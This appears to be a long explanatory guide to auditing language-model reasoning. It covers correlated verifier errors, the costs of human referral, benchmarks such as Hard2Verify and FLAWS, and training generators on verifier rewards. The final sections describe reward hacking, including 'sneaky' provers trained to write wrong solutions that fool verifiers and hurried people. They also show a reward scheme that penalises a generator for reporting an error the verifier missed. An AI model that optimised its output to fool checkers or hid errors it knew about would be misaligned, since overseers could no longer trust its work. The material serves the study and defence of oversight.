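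Wrong answers from stronger generators are harder for verifiers to detect. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The verifier and the second generator come from the same developer, which may account for some of the difference, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, whereas a strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, leaving few signs of the error in the text.

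A more capable verifier doesn't necessarily solve this. When Zhou and colleagues used verifiers to filter strong generators' answers to mathematics problems, GPT-4o improved accuracy little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither raised it by more than about ten percentage points.

An auditor should choose a second reviewer by counting the errors that both reviewers miss on a sample with known answers, rather than by picking a model with a different name or maker. In Song's main comparison, Claude found 37% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 43%. Together they found 57%, less than the 64% expected if their misses had been independent. After two capable models have reviewed an answer, checking it with a calculation or a search is likely to reveal more than adding a third model.

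### How much repeated checks add

A strict way to combine verdicts is to accept an answer only if it passes every check. *Odds Law* predicts how fast reliability rises with more checks if the verifier's errors are independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes the case where the errors are correlated.

Take 1,000 answers, of which 500 are right and 500 are wrong. Suppose for now that every right answer passes every check. If a wrong answer has an average chance m of passing all k checks, 500 right answers and 500 × m wrong ones remain. The reliability r, meaning the share of the remaining answers that are right, is therefore 500 ÷ (500 + 500m). If a share p of the answers was right at the start, the general formula is:

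r = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × m)

If each check passes 30% of the wrong answers, 150 remain after one check, so r is 500/650, or 77%. If the checks were independent, a wrong answer would pass all five with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so about one wrong answer would remain and r would be 99.8%.

In practice some wrong answers are much more convincing than others. An obvious error may pass 1% of the time and a subtle one 90%, even if the average is 30%. The first check removes most of the obvious errors, so later checks face the errors that the verifier is worst at catching. Han measures this with the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. A correlation of 0 means that one verdict says nothing about the other, and 1 means that the second always repeats the first. For two checks that each pass a share f of the wrong answers, with correlation c:

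m = f² + c × f × (1 − f)

With f = 0.3 and c = 0.3, m is 0.09 + 0.063 = 0.153, so about 77 wrong answers remain instead of the 45 expected if the reviewers' errors were independent.

For more than two checks, Han also has to assume how the chance of passing varies from one wrong answer to another. The assumption is a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose shape here follows from the average of 0.3 and the correlation of 0.3. For five checks it gives:

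m = 0.300 × 0.510 × 0.623 × 0.694 × 0.742 = 0.049

Each number is the share of the remaining wrong answers that pass the next check. The first check lets through 30% of them, and the fifth lets through 74% of those still left. Putting m = 0.049 into the formula gives a reliability of 95.3%, not 99.8%.

| Checks passed | Wrong answers left of 500, if independent | Wrong answers left of 500, with correlation 0.3 | Reliability, if independent | Reliability, with correlation 0.3 |
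|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 77 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 14 | 48 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | over 99.9% | 98.2% |

A blind spot limits reliability more firmly. If the verifier always passes 10% of the 500 wrong answers, those 50 remain however often it checks, and reliability can't exceed 500/550, or 91%. Only a check that catches some of those 50 can raise reliability above 91%.

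Han's mathematical model has not been peer reviewed and has been tested only on synthetic data. The simulations generated verdicts under the model's own assumptions, so they show that the estimation method works when those assumptions hold, but not that real verifiers follow this curve. However, Han cites a 2026 study by Kohli that supports the general warning with evidence from real models. In that study, nine leading judges from seven model families together supplied about as much information as two independent votes.

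An auditor can estimate the correlation by running the verifier twice on each of a set of wrong answers from the generator. Suppose each check passes 300 of 1,000 wrong answers, and 153 pass both. Rearranging the formula for two checks gives:

c = (0.153 − 0.3²) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3

If the result is close to zero, repeating the check is a cheap way to gain reliability. If it is large, the money is better spent on a different kind of check. But two verdicts per answer aren't enough to measure the size of a blind spot. Han's simulations compared errors that always passed, which limit reliability to 91%, with errors that passed 97% of the time, which set no limit. Five verdicts per answer could barely distinguish the two kinds, and separating them took 50.

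### When extra checks do harm

Real verifiers also reject some right answers, and requiring an answer to pass every check makes this worse. If t is the average chance that a right answer passes all k checks, the formula becomes:

r = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × m)

In Han's example, a single check passes 67% of right answers and, as before, 30% of wrong ones. The verifier is therefore useful on average. But few right answers are so clear that it almost always passes them, while some wrong answers nearly always get through. Starting again with 500 right and 500 wrong answers gives these results:

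| Checks passed | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69.0% |
| 3 | 165 | 48 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 28 | 9 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 62.3% |

After the fifth check, each new one removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, so reliability falls. Even after five checks, when reliability is highest, the procedure has discarded more than four fifths of the right answers. Those rejections only add time and expense if the generator can produce more answers. But if it can produce only one, requiring five passes will usually reject that answer even when it is right.

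A majority vote among checks is less strict, but adding votes can also make accepted answers less likely to be right. Suppose a single check accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a majority of several checks accepts 90% and 50%. Acceptances of wrong answers grow by a quarter and acceptances of right answers by only an eighth, so if half the answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 67% to 64%. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower this share exactly when they increase acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of right ones. Real model judges met this condition on MATH500 but not on GPQA, so an auditor has to test a voting rule on the kind of question it will be used for.

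### Accept, resample, revise or refer

After collecting the verdicts, the auditor can accept the answer, ask the generator for a new one, have it correct the existing one, or refer it to a person. The choice depends on the results of the checks and on how the effort of another check compares with the harm a mistake would do.

Accepting makes sense when no supported objection remains and the expected loss from a hidden error is smaller than the cost of looking further. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for content moderation. It estimates how likely the model's decision is to be right and sends the case to a person if that estimate is below a threshold based on the two costs. The same reasoning gives a simple test for referring an answer:

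chance of an error × share of errors the person would catch × cost of an error > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs $20 and a wrong answer would cost $500. After five checks with a correlation of 0.3, the answer has a 4.7% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who catches every error would prevent an average loss of about $23, so the review is worth paying for. An auditor who assumed independence would estimate the loss at about $1 and accept the answer without review. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the benefit falls to $19 and accepting the answer is slightly cheaper. If a mistake would cost $50,000, a review would be worthwhile even after ten checks.

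The same figures show when to stop adding automatic checks. If right answers always pass, the second check reduces the expected loss per accepted answer by about $49, and the tenth by about $1.50.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that verify citations, found that checks by language models cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools. It concludes that model checks are worth the cost mainly when errors are common or when a person will filter out the false alarms. It therefore makes sense to run cheap tools first and use models on what remains. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) presents a method that chooses among cheap verifiers for each question and can also use a costly, more reliable check. An earlier method that it describes uses one cheap verifier with two thresholds. A common way to apply them is to accept answers that score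 above the upper threshold, reject those below the lower one, and send only the rest to the costly check. But a wrong answer can score above the upper threshold if the cheap verifier can't detect the error, so the auditor should also send some high-scoring answers to the costly check.

Resampling is useful if the generator sometimes gets the question right and the verifier can recognise when it does. Iyengar gives a formula for the chance of ending with a right answer after N independent attempts, when the auditor picks at random among those the verifier accepts:

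chance of success = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. If the generator is right 40% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a is 0.36 and s is 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54. The chance of success is 36% with one attempt and 60% with three, and it never exceeds a/s, or 67%, however many attempts are allowed. Lu and colleagues tested this limit by letting generators try up to ten times, and found that it predicted well which pairs of generator and verifier would improve most.

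No fixed rule for dividing a budget between attempts and checks works everywhere. Iyengar tested several, including always using the strongest model, and each fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best possible choice in at least one setting. Planning the division from a small sample with known answers came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting tested.

Revising is better than starting again when a check has found a specific fault and provided evidence for it. In the electricity example, the IEA's page and the calculator's result show the generator what to correct in steps 2 and 4.

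If the only feedback is a model's verdict on its own answer, revision can entrench errors. When Jin and colleagues had a model answer, check itself and revise over five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end and had passed the model's own check. With the narrower image check, accuracy stayed at about 41%.

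Some disputes need a person to settle them because the models have no further evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that models can produce work faster than the people responsible for it can review it. It recommends using automatic monitoring to direct human attention to cases that need judgment, with a named person making the final decision. It notes that people engage more with checking when it takes less effort or when the consequences of an error are more obvious. A referral should therefore state the disputed point, the evidence on each side and what depends on the answer, so that the reviewer doesn't have to read the whole chain of thought.

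The corrected electricity answer may still need such a referral, because nobody has confirmed that the IEA's figures for 2024 and 2025 count the same kinds of facility. Asking the generator again won't settle this, because it will probably use the same two figures, and another model reading the same pages would have no better evidence. The auditor could accept the answer for a school essay, with a note about the uncertainty. But if the projection will inform a decision about building a power station, someone should first ask the IEA whether the figures are comparable.

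## Testing an audit on errors that are already known

The more often several checks approve the same wrong answers, the less an auditor can trust an answer that passes them all. An auditor can measure this overlap only on cases where the wrong steps are already known. In normal use nobody sees the errors an audit misses, so this test has to come before anyone relies on the audit.

### Building the test set

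The best test cases are chains of thought from the generator being audited, on the kind of question it will get in use. Experts label every step before they see the audit's verdicts, which could influence them. Labelling is slow. For *Hard2Verify*, mathematicians spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution and 63 minutes reviewing the grades. At that rate, grading and reviewing 50 solutions would take about 127 hours.

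Planting errors is cheaper, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. The corrected electricity example could supply three test cases:

- the corrected chain, with nothing changed
- the same chain with 458 TWh instead of 485 TWh in step 2
- the same chain without the condition "if growth continues" in step 5

The unchanged chain matters as much as the other two. Without it, an audit that flagged every step would get a perfect score. It also shows whether the planted error caused a flag, since an audit that flags step 2 whichever figure it contains hasn't detected the misprint.

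An unchanged chain can have problems of its own, though. If an audit flagged the growth rate in step 3 because the IEA's two figures may not be comparable, the doubt would be real, but the test would count it as a false alarm. Someone should read at least a sample of the apparent false alarms before counting them.

The audit also has to be tested with the same models, prompts and settings as in real use, because results at one setting are a poor guide to results at another. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its score for judging steps rose from 61 to 75 out of 100. The score of the smaller gpt-oss-20B rose from 60 to 71. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort readings by the smaller model barely helped.

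If the auditor adjusts the prompts after seeing the results, the final version needs to be tested on new cases. Qiu and Gill's evidence rule, for example, raised their score, but they measured the gain on the same 100 code changes whose failures had suggested the rule.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of an audit's accuracy. If an audit catches 40 of 50 known errors, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. If it raises no false alarms on 30 correct chains, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. The uncertainty is even larger when many of the test steps come from the same few solutions, because one misunderstanding can cause several misses.

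### When errors are rare

Suppose the test gives a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the auditor then checks 1,000 steps, of which 5% are wrong:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong steps | 40 | 10 |
| 950 correct steps | 95 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, point to real errors. Of the steps without a flag, 98.8% are correct, compared with 95% of all steps. The audit is therefore useful, but someone has to check more than three flags for each error found.

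The false-alarm rate is higher for whole chains than for single steps. If each correct step has an independent 10% chance of being flagged, a correct ten-step chain has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of having no false alarms, so the audit flags 65% of such chains. Keeping that below 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. Even at 1% per step, the audit would flag 63% of correct chains with 100 steps.

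False alarms can also make an audit look better at catching flawed chains than it is. In a ten-step chain with one wrong step, the audit flags that step 80% of the time but flags at least one step 92% of the time, because it sometimes misses the error and flags a correct step instead. A test that checks only whether a chain was flagged would count those cases as successes.

False alarms often aren't independent. If they all fell in the same few chains, a rate of 10% per step would affect only 10% of correct chains. An auditor who plans to accept or reject whole answers should therefore measure the false alarm rate on whole answers instead of calculating it from the rate per step.

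### Natural errors in olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* tests verifiers on errors that leading models made unprompted. The problems come from ten recent competitions, and most ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a verifier can't simply compare the last line with an answer it remembers. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics and process reward models, and scored them by balanced accuracy:

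balanced accuracy = (share of correct steps passed + share of wrong steps flagged) ÷ 2

A verifier that passes everything gets 50%, however few errors the solutions contain. The table shows six of the verifiers:

| Verifier | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% | 83.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7% | 5.5% | 78.1% |
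| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22.1% | 10.5% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 1.6% | 54.3% |

Llama has the lowest false-alarm rate only because, like many of the weaker verifiers, it flags very little.

An unusually high share of the steps in this test, 42%, are wrong, and 91% of GPT-5's flags pointed to real errors. If only 5% of the steps had been wrong, and GPT-5 had still flagged the same share of wrong steps and the same share of correct ones, 42% of its flags would have pointed to real errors.

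Only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct in every step. GPT-5 flagged six of these (14%) as having at least one wrong step, and it flagged 148 of the 158 flawed solutions. If its false alarms had been independent across steps, it would have flagged about 42% of correct solutions of average length, so most of the false alarms must have fallen in solutions that also contained real errors, or in a few that it misread badly.

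Finding the first error was harder. When asked to name it, GPT-5 picked the right step in 99 of the 158 flawed solutions and correctly reported no error in 33 of the 42 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 70.6%. Asking it to judge every step and then taking the first one it marked as wrong raised this to 76.7%, and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5% to 66.1%. Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging every step makes a model read more closely. Several weaker models did worse when judging every step, on a related score that penalises missed errors more heavily, so an auditor should test both prompts. Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable, since even experts in Yeadon and colleagues' study of physics solutions often disagreed by a step about where the first error was.

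A verifier's score on an easier test is a poor guide to its score on a harder one. ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, also tests whether verifiers can find the first error, but its problems range from grade-school to olympiad level, most have a single final answer, and weaker models wrote the solutions. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Each score is the harmonic mean of the two shares in the formula above, so it drops to nearly zero when a verifier misses almost every error.

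The drop is large, but Pandit and colleagues are too harsh in describing 37.3 as well below random guessing. They set random guessing at 50, although someone who picked a step at random from a nine-step solution would rarely find the first error. The drop may have happened partly because process reward models often learn to predict whether a solution will reach the right final answer, and a proof has no such answer to predict.

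The generator affects the false-alarm rate as well as recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% of those in GPT-5's. An auditor who measured the false-alarm rate on one model's work and then audited the other's could misjudge that rate by a factor of about two.

The mathematicians who labelled the steps saw official solutions and could use language models as aids, so some labels may reflect a model's judgement. They also counted a step as wrong if its justification was inadequate, so an auditor with a more lenient standard would get different rates for the same verifiers. The verifiers all date from 2025 or earlier, and Barkallah and colleagues have since found about 90% of the wrong steps by rewriting proofs as blocks and checking them eight times.

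### When the labels are incomplete

Research papers with known errors can be used to test an audit outside competition mathematics. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Authors can leave a note explaining the withdrawal, but many notes just mention "some mistakes". The researchers therefore kept only papers whose notes named an error that a reader could find in the paper itself. That left 1,225 papers, mostly in mathematics and physics, and they tested models on 245 of them.

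Each model could report up to five problems per paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 then judged whether any report matched the authors' note, and both had to agree. o3 found the stated error in 48.2% of papers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in only 11.0%, partly because it reported no problems in 65% of papers. It found 24.1% when given the papers' source text instead of PDFs, so its low score reflects trouble reading the files as well as finding errors. This is another reason to test the whole audit and not just its critic.

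The choice of judge changed the results even more. Judging the same o3 reports, Gemini alone counted a match in 80.4% of papers and o3 alone in 50.2%. In one case, a model had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the authors' note mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini rated it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation.

False alarms are harder to measure on such papers, because a report that doesn't match the note may still describe a real error. Zhang and Abernethy had the two judges decide whether each reported problem was real, and estimated precision at 29.5% for o3 and 35.2% for Gemini. These figures weren't checked against human labels. The judges accepted 350 of o3's reports, although it had found the stated error in only about 118 papers. Either the papers contained many other errors or the judges were too lenient, and the experiment can't show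 which. It also included no papers known to be sound, so it gives no false-alarm rate for sound papers.

A smaller dataset can be labeled more reliably. *SPOT*, the dataset described in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, contains 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. Its creators checked these errors with the papers' authors and with human annotators, but the papers may still contain errors that aren't listed.

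### Planted errors and the number of guesses

Planting an error in a sound paper avoids much of this uncertainty. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started with 623 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. For each paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 separately listed the main claims and rewrote passages so that the argument no longer supported one of those claims. Each model could change several passages to keep the paper consistent. The final test contains 713 altered papers, each with one planted error.

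Two of the three annotators, all machine-learning researchers, checked each of 58 planted errors and agreed that 57 were valid. Scoring was more reliable than with the withdrawn papers because the researchers knew exactly which passages contained the error. The automatic scoring differed from the annotators on seven of the 253 results where they agreed with each other about whether a model had found the error.

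Each model returned up to ten suspicious passages, starting with the most serious. GPT-5 did best, and its results show how recall depends on the number of guesses:

| Passages considered | Planted errors found by GPT-5 | Passages to read per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 11 |
| 3 | 19.2% | 16 |
| 6 | 30.0% | 20 |
| 10 | 39.1% | 26 |

The last column assumes that GPT-5 always used every guess. Reading all ten passages in each paper would turn up more errors than reading only the first, but each additional error would take more work. Not all of the other passages are false alarms, since an accepted paper can contain real errors too. Still, a recall figure for such an audit is meaningless without the number of guesses.

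The errors are also unusually hard. Xi and colleagues discarded any that the inserting model judged too easy, then had a fresh copy of that model search the altered paper and discarded any it found. This left 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's. All five models that took the test did worse on the errors from GPT-5, which had gone through the harsher selection. GPT-5 itself found 44% of Gemini's errors and, by subtraction, about 31% of its own. Its overall rate of 39.1% is therefore for errors that a strong model had already missed once, and is weak evidence of how many ordinary errors it would catch.

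*SciReview* (2026) addresses false alarms more directly. Experts wrote realistic research texts, and a specialist planted a few conceptual errors in each and explained them. The specialists avoided errors that a reader could expose by looking up a fact or noticing a contradiction. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, more than any other model, but its score fell to 10% under a rule that disqualifies any run with a false positive. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under that rule, and the specialists rated its reviews highest. No model found all the errors in more than one text.

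The score that matters depends on how the flags are used. An author with a week before submission may prefer GPT-5.4's longer list and discard the false alarms. A program that automatically rejects any flagged text would do much better with Gemini.

### Comparing models with human reviewers

*Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a preprint from October 2026, compares models with people on the same planted errors. The team, led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, extended a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers for a medical journal read up to three reports of clinical trials. The 2008 researchers had planted nine major and five minor errors in the reports, such as a flawed procedure for randomly assigning patients to treatments.

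According to the Polish news site Geekweek, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and the human reviewers found 27%. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest of the 15 models found more than half. Because the 2008 reports and their errors might have been in the models' training data, the team also planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training ended. The models had no internet access, and the best result was 99%.

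The human figure is consistent with other accounts of the 2008 study. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors (29% to 33%), depending on the paper. The press figure of 27% may also count the minor errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* adds that nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none.

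But nobody had told the reviewers that the reports contained planted errors or asked them to list every fault, so many may have stopped once they had found one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a co-author of *FLAWS*, told *Science* that the comparison is somewhat unfair to people because a language model doesn't stop looking. The models also had the benefit of reporting guidelines that were not yet in common use in 2008. A fairer test would give people and models the same instructions and ask both to list every error.

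This objection affects only the gap between people and models. The models' recall is still high enough to need an explanation, given that GPT-5 found only 39.1% of the errors in *FLAWS*. Opus 5.5 is a much newer model, but the tests also differ. Clinical trials follow strict rules about how to assign patients, measure outcomes and report results, so a model can compare a paper with a familiar list of requirements. The second set of trials contained the same 14 types of error as the first, according to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026). The errors in *FLAWS* fit no fixed list, and a strong model had already failed to find them.

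The scoring could also favour the models slightly. Гоменюк reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 judged the reviews against a fixed answer key, without being told who wrote them. The key limits the influence of the judges' opinions, but a judge from the same company as the top-scoring model might still score that model's wording more generously.

The team also tested unaltered papers. Geekweek says models reported faults in 14% to 29% of these controls, but doesn't specify whether that means whole papers or separate checks for each type of error. If it means separate checks, a model that wrongly reported each of 14 types 14% of the time, independently, would raise at least one false alarm in 88% of sound papers.

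Some of those reports may have been right. The most common complaint about unaltered papers, including those from leading medical journals, was that the conclusions went further than the results supported. Whether they did is a matter of judgement, and editors can accept a paper that has this fault. The 14% to 29% figure therefore probably overestimates the false-alarm rate, whatever unit it measures. Human reviewers would be needed to find out by how much.

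### Are planted errors easier or harder to find?

Some planted errors are easier to find because the change doesn't fit the surrounding text. If someone replaces 485 with 458 in step 2 of the electricity example but leaves growth of 16.9% in step 3, a critic can spot the contradiction without looking at the source. A model that misreads the figure on its own will then calculate growth of 10.4%, so its steps will agree. Pandit and colleagues avoided planted errors for a similar reason because, they note, PRMBench, an earlier test in which a language model inserted errors into correct solutions, may not represent the mistakes that models really make.

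A critic may also share the misunderstanding that caused a natural error. Phan and colleagues found that models recovered from planted errors far more often than from wrong conclusions they had reached themselves, although the natural errors tended to occur on harder problems. If the critic resembles the generator, a test on planted errors could therefore overestimate how well the audit catches natural ones.

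Selection can also make planted errors harder to find than natural ones. *FLAWS* kept only errors that a model had failed to find, *SciReview* used several leading models to select difficult ones, and the people who planted bugs for CriticGPT looked for ones that an existing critic sometimes missed. Natural errors include many simple slips that such a filter would remove. Natural test sets, such as collections of withdrawn papers, are also selective, because they contain only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

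None of the tests described here ran the same verifier on planted and natural errors matched for subject, type and difficulty, so there is no general way to convert a score on one kind of error into a score on the other. For example, GPT-5 scored 39.1% on planted errors and o3 scored 48.2% on withdrawn papers, but the two tests also differed in field, scoring rules and number of guesses.

An auditor can correct for one difference, the mix of error types. Suppose an audit catches 95% of planted calculation errors and 40% of planted omissions. On a test with equal numbers of each, its recall is about 68%. If a sample of the generator's own errors turns out to be 20% calculations and 80% omissions, the expected recall in use is:

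0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%

This still assumes that natural omissions are as easy to catch as planted ones. To check, the auditor can run the audit on the natural sample too. If it catches only 30% of the omissions there, the auditor should use that lower figure when deciding whether to accept an answer. Planted errors remain useful for comparing two versions of the audit, since both can be tested on the same changes and their false alarms can be counted on the unaltered texts.

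## Training a model on its auditor's verdicts

A test on known errors measures how well an audit works on one generator. If a developer then trains that generator using the auditor's verdicts as the reward, the measured recall may no longer hold because the generator has changed. Suppose an auditor never detects missing conditions. It will give "Data-centre electricity use will reach 1,060 TWh in 2030" the same reward as a version that starts "If growth continues at 2025's rate". Training then doesn't penalise dropping conditions, and will favour it if the shorter version attracts fewer objections on other grounds.

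### The training loop

Developers train on verdicts with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. One round has five steps:

1. The generator writes several solutions to each problem.
2. The auditor checks each solution.
3. Software turns each verdict into a number, the reward.
4. The software adjusts the generator so that solutions with high rewards become more likely and solutions with low rewards less likely.
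5. The developer collects new solutions that the auditor judged wrongly, labels them, and retrains the auditor on them.

Shao and colleagues used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization for the fourth step. It compares each solution with others to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an approved solution gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. If the auditor approves four of eight solutions, each of the four has an advantage of 1. If it approves only one of eight, that solution has an advantage of 2.6, so training reinforces it more strongly. A lone approval usually means the problem is hard for the generator, and on hard problems an approval is more likely to be a mistake.

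The invented figures below show what can happen if training removes every kind of solution the auditor rejects and keeps the rest in their original proportions.

| Solutions per 1,000 | Right | Wrong, and the auditor objects | Wrong, and the auditor approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium problems, before training | 200 | 750 | 50 |
| Medium problems, after training | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| Hard problems, before training | 10 | 940 | 50 |
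| Hard problems, after training | 167 | 0 | 833 |

Training raises accuracy on the medium problems from 20% to 80%. On the hard problems, five in six solutions after training are wrong but look right to the auditor. In both cases the auditor's recall falls from about 95% to zero, because the only errors left are ones it can't detect. Real training is less clear-cut, but the fifth step is meant to prevent this outcome.

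### Rewarding steps or answers

The simplest verdict to train on is whether the final answer matches a key. This check takes little effort, but it rewards right answers reached by wrong steps. The alternative is to reward each step.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early comparison of two reward models, one trained on whether final answers were right and the other on about 800,000 human labels for single steps. They used each model to select from many GPT-4 solutions to the same problem. The step-trained model's selections were right on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams that were new at the time, its selections were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

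The two models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment that changed only the labels, which came from the large step-trained model instead of humans. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. Labels for whole solutions did worse, and those based on an answer key did worst, probably because they counted solutions with faulty reasoning as correct if the final answer was right.

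An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that step labels and answer labels led to similar final accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues think their own results differ because of scale, since they found that a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of answer labels.

This is good evidence that step labels make a better judge, but much weaker evidence about training a generator. Lightman and colleagues deliberately kept their generator fixed, so it could not learn which errors the judge misses. A judge can be excellent at choosing among ordinary solutions and still fail on solutions optimized to get a high score from it.

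"Let's Verify Step by Step" offers some evidence about refreshing an auditor. The researchers mostly sent labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, since the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In the smaller experiment, they estimated that this made each label as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones. But when they also retrained the model that picked the solutions between rounds, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the final reward models were no better.

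Later theory has weakened the case for collecting step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the training data cover the possible solutions, learning from final results is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can be large in practice; if it were the square of the number of steps, it would be 10,000 for 100 steps. Step labels could therefore still have a big practical advantage, though the paper attributes any observed gap to weaknesses in current algorithms.

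The paper also proves that a step's advantage, roughly how much the step changes the chance of success, can serve as an ideal step reward. If a model succeeds in 40% of continuations before a step and 70% after it, the reward is 0.3. Nobody has to label steps by hand, but like the labels in *Math-Shepherd*, this reward measures progress towards the answer, not whether the step is true.

Leaving the steps unrewarded also has a drawback. When Yu and colleagues rewarded small models only for their answers, the models' reasoning was often vague or unused. Adding rewards for causal importance and sufficiency improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy.

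### Training for solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach rewards the generator for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model in turn:

- a small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct
- a "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts
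- a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts

Training rewards the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. These solutions become training examples for the next verifier, which may then learn to reject them before the helpful prover starts producing similar ones. The method only works on problems with known answers, because the trainer has to know which solutions are correct.

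During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the reader. This supports the idea that text a weak model can check is also easier for people to check. The rise in accuracy is measured from the prover's starting point, so it doesn't show whether a prover trained only to be correct would have done better.

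The same people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. A solution optimised to fool a small model therefore tends to fool a hurried person too. If the reward in an ordinary training run has a flaw, someone who reads the results quickly may not notice it.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains on its own verifier

Shao and colleagues used a verifier's scores to train a generator on proofs, where there is often no final answer to compare with a key. The verifier gives each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier checks whether its criticism is justified. The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and receives:

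reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The proof score comes from the verifier. The assessment score is high when the generator's own score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds its reasons sound. A response in the wrong format gets nothing. Working through the formula, and assuming the meta-verifier is fully satisfied, gives these rewards:

| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
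|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal error, which the verifier catches | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error, which the verifier catches | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal error, which the verifier misses | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal error, which the verifier misses | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

In the first five rows, the incentive works as intended: admitting a flaw earns a higher reward than denying it, and fixing the flaw earns the highest. In the last two rows the incentive is reversed, and a generator that detects an error the verifier misses loses 0.24 by reporting it. This happens because the honesty reward depends on agreement with the verifier, so it can only be as good as the verifier.

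That makes the refresh step important. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the trained verifier. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined both skills. The improved generator's proofs that were hard for the verifier to assess became new training data. At first, people labelled these proofs, using the verifier's criticisms as a guide. In the last two rounds, the automatic labelling described earlier replaced people entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

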